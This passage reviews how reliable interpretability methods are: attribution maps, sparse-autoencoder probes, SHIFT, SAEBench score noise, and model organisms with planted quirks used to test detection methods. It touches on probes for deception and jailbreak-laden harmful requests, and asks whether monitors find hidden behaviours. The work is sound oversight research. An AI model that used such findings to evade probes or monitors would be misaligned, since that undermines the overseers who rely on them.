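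Of the 100 trained networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently highlighted the altered regions. SHAP, which estimates an input's Shapley value (the average change in the output when that input joins a set of the others), did best, with 69% of its weight on those regions. They covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%.

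The methods were also better at showing a watermark's presence than its absence, even though the network used that absence to choose the other class. A map of an unmarked image could therefore mislead an analyst by highlighting part of the bird.

The same approach works for text. In beer reviews with random labels, the team changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the classifier's summary of the review. The articles received 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select some words and then classify using only those did much better, selecting almost exactly the right words in most settings. When the team made the articles in half of each review irrelevant, these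 models sometimes selected the irrelevant ones too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run". Before applying a method to a real network, the developer trains another network that is certain to use a known cue and checks whether the method finds it. If it doesn't, the developer has good reason not to trust the method with that kind of cue. Finding the cue is weaker evidence that the method will work on the real network, because the cue that matters there may be less visible than the planted one.

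### Inputs that matter but predict nothing

An attribution map can highlight an input that the network really uses and still mislead the reader. Take an example from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The label z is 1 or −1. One sensor records the label plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and another records only the noise, x₂ = η. With noise of 3 or −3, there are four equally likely cases:

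| Label z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The second sensor alone doesn't help predict the label, since z is 1 half the time whether x₂ is 3 or −3. The sign of x₁ gives the right label in only two of the four cases. But x₁ − x₂ always gives the right label, so a correct model gives the inputs weights of 1 and −1. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

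The gradient of this model is (1, −1), so a gradient map shows the two inputs as equally important. If the second sensor recorded the noise at half strength, the correct weights would be 1 and −2, and the input that predicts nothing would look twice as important as the other. Wilming and colleagues worked out the results of many popular methods for a more general version of this example. They found that integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one example) and permutation importance (which measures how much worse a model does when an input's values are shuffled) all assign importance to the suppressor.

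A few methods don't, including one that replaces each weight with the covariance between its input and the model's output. In the table, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and (3 − 3 − 3 + 3)/4 = 0 for x₂.

Whether the other methods are wrong to credit x₂ depends on the question. The model does depend on x₂, since changing it from 3 to 5 in the first row changes the output from 1 to −1. Wilming and colleagues count the credit as an error because they call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the label. The map is correct about what the model uses, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ predicts the label and that the model has learned a shortcut. An editing test can't prevent this mistake, because it also shows that the model relies on x₂.

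This mistake can lead a developer to "fix" the model by removing x₂, which leaves it with noisy data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a protected attribute, such as race or sex. A high importance score doesn't show that the model bases its predictions on the attribute, because the model may be using it to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a model that predicts diabetes from blood glucose and the carbohydrates patients ate at breakfast before the test. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes, and 15% of patients have it. Glucose is 85 plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. After a carbohydrate intake of 20, a glucose reading of 125 implies about a 96% chance of diabetes. After an intake of 100, the same reading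 implies a chance below 0.01%, because breakfast accounts for the raised glucose. The Shapley values therefore show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader could take as advice to eat more carbohydrates.

A simple check is whether the input predicts the label by itself. If it doesn't, it may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with other inputs. For example, if two independent inputs are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product, neither predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe use inputs of 0 and 1 for this example, but then each input does predict the label, since the product is always 0 when either input is 0.) Martin and Haufe propose calculating each input's importance while intervening on the other inputs instead of observing them. In the diabetes example, this gives breakfast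 no importance. The calculation requires knowing which variables cause which, and nobody knows this for the pixels of a photograph.

### Bright watermarks in networks that never saw one

A watermark can be a suppressor too. A translucent watermark on half of the cat pictures and half of the dog pictures doesn't predict the animal, but a network might use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the fur underneath. The attribution map would then highlight the watermark, and an analyst would probably report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

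In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the confounded version, a watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it was on half of each, and the third version had no watermark. The networks trained on the confounded version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on pictures with the same imbalance but 0.79 on balanced ones, while networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both.

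The team then made attribution maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods, including the version of LRP used for the horse finding. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the picture's average importance per pixel. This happened for all three kinds of network, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of that area. The kind of training explained only 2% to 3% when confounded networks were compared with balanced ones.

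Suppression therefore can't be the main explanation, since the networks trained without watermarks could not have learned it. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps respond mostly to whatever stands out in the picture, and a simple edge detector gave similar results. They also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet for two of the methods, the watermark now reduced the importance assigned to its area. An analyst could get opposite results from the same picture depending on how its colours are encoded.

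This weakens the usual account of the horse classifier, in which the map revealed what the model had learned, because the map might have highlighted a bright tag in a corner anyway. The conclusion that the Fisher vector model used the tag is still sound, because removing and inserting the tag changed its answers. Visual prominence also can't fully explain that model's map, since the deep network's map highlighted the horse on the same pictures. But the map was useful mainly for suggesting what to edit. After finding a candidate cue this way, an analyst should edit it and check whether it is associated with the label in the training data. If the edit changes the network's answers and the association exists, the network has probably learned a shortcut.

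### Removing a cue by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders to find and remove a cue, with a method called SHIFT. They tested it on the profession task mentioned earlier, where the training data were short biographies of male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

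The team trained linear classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the latents that contributed most to their accuracy. Ablating every latent separately would take too long, so it estimated each effect from a gradient. If m measures the classifier's performance and a is the latent's activation, then the effect of setting the latent to zero is roughly

(∂m/∂a) × (0 − a)

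This is inaccurate for some parts of the network, so the team averaged the gradient over ten points between a and zero. The procedure selected 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

The researchers then read the texts on which each latent fires most strongly and looked at which words it makes the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted language associated with women in women's biographies. They set these latents to zero and, in an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set in per cent, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession:

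| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

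After retraining, both classifiers were as accurate overall as ones trained on balanced data. Retraining on biased biographies did not bring the bias back, presumably because little information about gender was left in the activations. The classifiers' answers had matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time for Pythia and 81.9% for Gemma, and both fell to about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text by how similar its activations are to a list of concept vectors, did better than SHIFT on Gemma before retraining but worse afterward.

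Removing random latents is an easy control to beat, because most latents in a large dictionary are inactive on any given biography. Removing random latents from among the 67 or 46 candidates would have been a harder control. For Gemma, even that would hardly test the researchers' judgement, because they removed 43 of the 46 candidates, and any other choice of 43 would include at least 40 of the same latents. A useful test would be to remove all 46 without reading them, retrain the classifier and see how well it does.

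Marks and colleagues also say that users of SHIFT don't need to know the cue in advance. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they built the training set around gender and then judged the latents themselves. They were in the same position as the informed participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study, who also did best with concept-based explanations.

### Why the task may be too easy

Other researchers later repeated the Pythia experiment and found that its result depends heavily on latents for single words. Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues removed come from the embedding layer, where the network has not yet combined any words. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

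The task doesn't require an autoencoder. The critics deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary probe on Pythia's first layer. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, the same method reached only 86.5%. With another model, a probe on the word embeddings alone reached 92.7%.

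These results don't show that SHIFT fails, and the critics conclude only that the dataset is too simple to show whether it is useful. Deleting the right words requires already knowing that the cue is gender, whereas SHIFT shows analysts latents from which they could discover it. That advantage depends on analysts being able to make the discovery, which the experiment didn't test. Later work has adapted SHIFT into a benchmark score for autoencoders and used more complex data, but mostly with concepts just as far from those that matter for safety.

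A harder test needs a cue that analysts can't remove by deleting a list of words. The critics suggest separating correct answers from flattering ones in reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, or improving a published deception probe. Another test could use the lie detectors that followed the prompt. Researchers could train a probe on data in which every lie obeys an instruction and every true answer disobeys one, then ask analysts to find and remove the latents for obedience. Deleting words wouldn't help much, because the same sentence can obey one prompt and disobey another.

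The analysts shouldn't know what the cue is, and some of the classifiers they examine should have no planted cue. Otherwise the test can't measure false alarms, and someone who expects to find a spurious cue can probably find one in any list of 50 latents.

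## Measuring whether one method gives more reliable features than another

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make false features less likely. A plain probe has thousands of weights that can fit noise or a quirk of the dataset, while a probe on a few autoencoder latents with clear meanings has much less freedom to do so. Researchers can test this by training both kinds of probe on the same task and comparing them on new data.

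### Plain probes against sparse ones

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets with binary labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token. Each sparse probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the classes. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied directly to the model's activations.

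Comparing the best sparse probe with the best baseline on the test set would favour whichever side had tried more options. The team therefore imitated a researcher with a pool of methods, who picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data for each dataset and then measures only that one on the test data:

gain = test AUROC of the pick from the full pool − test AUROC of the pick from the baselines alone

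The gain in test AUROC can be negative, because a method can score best on the validation data by chance. With balanced classes and plenty of data, the researcher would have picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

Sparse probes seemed more likely to help where a plain probe struggles, so the team also tried four harder settings:

| Setting | What the team changed | Comparison |
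|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without sparse probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | Pool with and without sparse probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One sparse probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | Translated, altered or harder test texts, for 8 datasets | One sparse probe against logistic regression |

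In the last two settings the validation data don't resemble the test data, so picking a method by validation score would make little sense.

Sparse probes gave no consistent advantage in any setting, and on shifted inputs they often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French translations of them. It didn't fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad. The probe failed because the latent was too specific, not because it had learned a spurious cue.

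Kantamneni and Engels, writing as Subhash and Josh in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describe several early wins for sparse autoencoders that disappeared when they improved the comparison. Sparse probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers picked the best method by its test score. They also seemed to win when they could use every token of a text. Against baselines that used only the last token, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information across tokens. (The paper mentions 60 datasets, but these percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, so the counts are small either way.)

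A commenter on the post objected to the team's use of layer 20 for every task, a layer chosen because the baselines did best there on average. If a concept has its own direction only at another layer, a sparse probe at layer 20 can't find it, while a plain probe can combine many weakly related directions. Choosing a layer for each method on validation data would have been fairer. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the living-room latent, which worked almost perfectly at layer 20 until the language changed.

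### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

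The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on new prompts similar to the training data and above 0.999 on the shifted set. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on similar prompts, but they transferred worse to the shifted set than the plain probe did. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

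Smith and colleagues point out that over-fitting can't explain the gap, since both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts from the original sources. The sparse probes must have relied more on correlations that didn't carry over, or missed part of the signal. Some evidence suggests they missed part of the signal. A plain probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the activations lost only 0.0018 on similar prompts but 0.048 on shifted ones. Testing only on similar prompts may therefore understate the importance of the information the autoencoder discards.

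The team had expected sparsity to favour the real signal, but lists several reasons why it might not. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may not have learned those concepts cleanly. The autoencoder may also have latents for the spurious cues that are as good as those for the signal, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents does not make it more likely to pick the right ones.

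After this and other negative results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But one task isn't enough to determine how useful they are, and when a plain probe is nearly perfect, another method could hardly do better. Plain probes can also fail badly, as the deception probe trained on role-play did.

Some failures affect both methods. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of familiar concepts, which cause trouble when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), and the training texts contain either the first two or the last two. Their activations are (1, 1) and (−0.8, 0.4). A difference-of-means probe for the first feature has weights (1.8, 0.6) and its boundary passes through the midpoint, (0.1, 0.7). A new text with the first and third features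 has the activation (0.2, −0.6), and its score is

1.8 × (0.2 − 0.1) + 0.6 × (−0.6 − 0.7) = −0.6

The probe classifies the first feature as absent, although it is present at full strength. In the paper's toy example, even autoencoders trained with the correct latents as labels failed to reconstruct the missing combination. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few directions separately for each input instead of computing them in one pass, recovered all the features. This result supports keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder, though a toy example can't show how much that would help on a language model.

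### Finding faults in datasets

Sparse autoencoders did better as a way of inspecting data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, since the harmful set was all instructions. The team removed such differences before training the probes it reports. They point out that the plain probe's excellent score therefore depends partly on a sparse autoencoder, which helped clean the probe's training data.

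Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One autoencoder latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The team later found the same cue without an autoencoder. They ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

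Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammar, marks as grammatical. Many of these labels looked wrong, and logistic regression picked out the same kind of sentences. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, people disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the differences may be the models' mistakes.

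On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. The two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the rest. This is not clear evidence for the autoencoder, because a classifier that follows the labels less closely will tend to do better where the labels are wrong and worse elsewhere.

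Subhash and Josh say that these faults were considerably easier to find with latents than with a plain probe, because public libraries already provide descriptions of the latents. They also expect that reading the probe's top tokens would miss a cue that was only the second or third most important. Nobody has yet measured how often each method finds a fault in a fixed amount of time, which would be more useful than another comparison of classifiers.

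### Choosing latents by meaning

Marks, who co-developed SHIFT, replied that the DeepMind experiment doesn't measure the quality of the dictionary. Even a perfect autoencoder might not give sparse probes that generalise better, because restricting a classifier to a few concepts doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person include or exclude latents according to their meaning, as SHIFT does. Such selection would matter most where nobody can collect data that separate the cue from the concept. For example, it may be hard to find data that distinguish a model saying what it believes from one saying what it expects its user to believe. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

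There is little evidence for this kind of selection. The original demonstration used the biographies dataset, which *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias bias in bios* describes as too simple to validate the method. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version on three of the shifted tasks. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, keeping only the best latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

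Selecting directions by meaning also doesn't require an autoencoder. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a language model selected ordinary directions of variation this way, and the deception probe transferred better. A fair test of autoencoder latents would therefore compare them with other directions that a person or model can interpret and select in the same way.

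### How much a score changes when nothing has changed

People who develop new autoencoders rarely run comparisons this large. Most use SAEBench, a standard set of automatic tests. Two of its scores descend from SHIFT, through a family of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data where a cue always accompanies the label, removes the N latents most associated with the cue, and computes

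SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

where the unbiased accuracy comes from a probe trained on data without the correlation. A score of 1 means the removal recovered everything that the bias had cost. By this formula, SHIFT's result on Pythia before retraining, 88.5% against 61.9% and 93.0%, would score 0.86. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession. The score is the accuracy that this probe loses minus the average loss of the probes for other classes.

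Chanin audited six of the tests in May 2026. The first check was to score the same public autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. With s estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold for a difference is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

These are some of the results for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B:

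| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

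The sae-probes test is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of SAEBench's original five. The larger number of datasets probably explains much of the test's stability. For TPP with 50 latents, a difference between two methods must be nearly as large as the score itself to be reliable.

Running each evaluation several times lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, it falls to about 2.3s with three runs per autoencoder and 1.5s with five. (The audit's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) But these thresholds account only for randomness in the evaluation. Anyone claiming that a training method is better, and not just one autoencoder, also has to account for differences between training seeds.

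One gain reported in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) is smaller than the noise. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. For TopK autoencoders, it raised TPP with 20 latents from 0.141 to 0.152, which the paper's table lists as a 7.96% improvement. The standard deviation of this score in Chanin's five runs was 0.016, so two single runs would have to differ by 0.063 for the difference to stand out from the noise. The gain of 0.011 is less than a fifth of that.

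Sarawatula and Klindt averaged over several models and settings, which reduces the noise. The settings they list make eight pairs of autoencoders. If the same standard deviation applies to all of them, the threshold falls to 0.063/√8, or about 0.022, which is still twice the gain. Their own test also found that the gain was not significant (p = 0.24), and they don't claim it as an improvement. The percentage alone could easily have misled a reader, and even a much larger percentage can be meaningless when a score is close to zero. For example, one public autoencoder has a TPP score of 0.025 with 10 latents in SAEBench's published results, but the same autoencoder averaged 0.037 in Chanin's reruns, which is 48% higher.

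Whitening raised TPP from 0.021 to 0.098 for the older type of autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. This increase exceeds even the threshold for single runs, so it is a real change in the score. The higher score means better features only if TPP measures feature quality.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them throughout. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, so an early version scored better than the finished one. TPP improved during training when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell for all four autoencoders when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four at the standard setting of 10 latents.

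A falling score doesn't prove that the test is wrong, because longer training could really make an autoencoder worse at separating concepts. Better evidence comes from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data and checked whether each score ranked them in the same order as their match to the true features. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse. The number in each column heading is how many latents the test used or removed:

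| Score | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

When SCR removes 500 latents, it tends to rank better dictionaries lower. A clean dictionary may represent the cue with only a few latents, so removing 500 would also remove many that the label depends on. At its standard setting, SCR did about as well as sparse probing, but it still scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

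Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation at this setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data, and takes this as a sign of unreliability. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when there is no relation, so chance could explain much of that variation. The evidence against SCR is mixed when it removes 10 latents, though it is strong when it removes many.

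Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, but the tests that did better can miss a faulty decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real autoencoder among its latents, so that each latent fired on the same texts as before but added a wrong direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing changed only from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes and auto-interpretability stayed at 0.881 and 0.790, because these three tests use only the pattern of firing. SCR dropped from 0.208 to about zero, and a test of causal editing dropped from 0.697 to 0.290. Someone who followed the recommendation and used only sae-probes would not notice the ruined decoder, so at least one test has to involve an intervention.

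### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Most papers on new autoencoders compare versions that differ in one detail. Chanin imitated this with four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. Each had three training seeds, and the audit scored every run at nine points during training. It then divided the variance of each score into three parts and computed

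share = V(version) / (V(version) + V(seed) + V(time))

V(version) is the variance between the four versions' averages, V(seed) is the variance between training runs of the same version, and V(time) is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share of variance due to version exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four of them are basic statistics about reconstruction and how many latents ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the "disentangle" part of the causal editing test.

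Even seven may be too many, because the simulation treats the nine scores from one training run as independent. They aren't, since a run that scores well by chance early on tends to keep scoring well. An ordinary analysis of variance that counts each run once gives the editing score an F of about 3 × 0.25/0.26 = 2.9, below the 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. The two sae-probes scores still reach significance.

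The 27 scores may instead have failed because the four versions have equally good features, in which case a good test should not separate them. Reconstruction ranked the versions in the same order for every seed, so they do differ in some way, but reconstruction is weak evidence about features. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who ran most of these tests once on similar autoencoders would learn little from the ranking. The scores agreed moderately well on the order when the autoencoders differed greatly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar versions.

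Researchers still use SCR and TPP, the two scores that did worst in the audit. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, uses SCR to show that its features are more useful. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used both scores six months after the audit.

### Models with planted behaviours

Another way to compare methods is to train a model to behave oddly in a known way, so that there is a right answer, and see which method finds it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. The result depends on whether the model is a fair test, which Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

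They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models of about a billion parameters. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. For each quirk they used seven kinds of training. Six added the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, invented documents such as news articles, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk to the data for a normal stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise by accident. They trained 61 models in all.

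A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all of them showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the model trained in the seventh way. The team also made 96 "students", each by training a fresh model of the other type on conversations written by a model that already had the quirk.

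It then tried four methods for finding the quirks. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens translates activations into the words they make more likely, and the Jacobian lens is a refinement that works better in early layers. The fourth method steers the model with the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

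These are the average success rates of the activation oracles, which had to identify the quirk from prompts unrelated to it:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Worked into the original training | 10.8% |
| Student, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Student of a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
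| Student of a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Oracles can seem to work fairly well if they are tested only on the usual kind of model organism, but they almost always seem to fail on students of models trained on answer pairs. The behaviour was about equally frequent in each comparison, so its strength can't explain the gap. The order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest, also changed with the quirk, the base model and the method of detection. A ranking of detection methods on one kind of model organism may therefore not hold on another.

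Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the activations. A student model learns from conversations in its teacher's ordinary style and doesn't pick up that trace. If this explanation is right, the methods succeeded partly by detecting the style of the training data, which is present alongside the quirk in these models but wouldn't be present with a behaviour that arose naturally. This is the same problem as a spurious feature, except that the confounder is in the benchmark.

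Earlier work had suggested diluting the quirk's training data with unrelated text as an easy remedy. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, dilution made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Reordering the training data made little difference, though the team checked this only for the baking quirk, which was already hard to find. Changing how the data were produced mattered more. Models that learned the submarine habit from synthetic data were consistently harder to interpret than those that learned it from existing text.

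The methods also did better when they could compare the model with its original version, but someone auditing a commercial model for a behaviour that arose during its main training usually has no such version.

It isn't clear which of these models is the right test. A model organism can be harder to interpret without being more realistic, and nobody knows how a naturally acquired tendency to deceive would look in a model's activations. Every student also had a different base model from its teacher, so the experiment can't show whether students with the same base model as their teachers would be as hard to interpret. The team recommends testing every method on models made in several ways, including students, and reporting how often each model shows the quirk.
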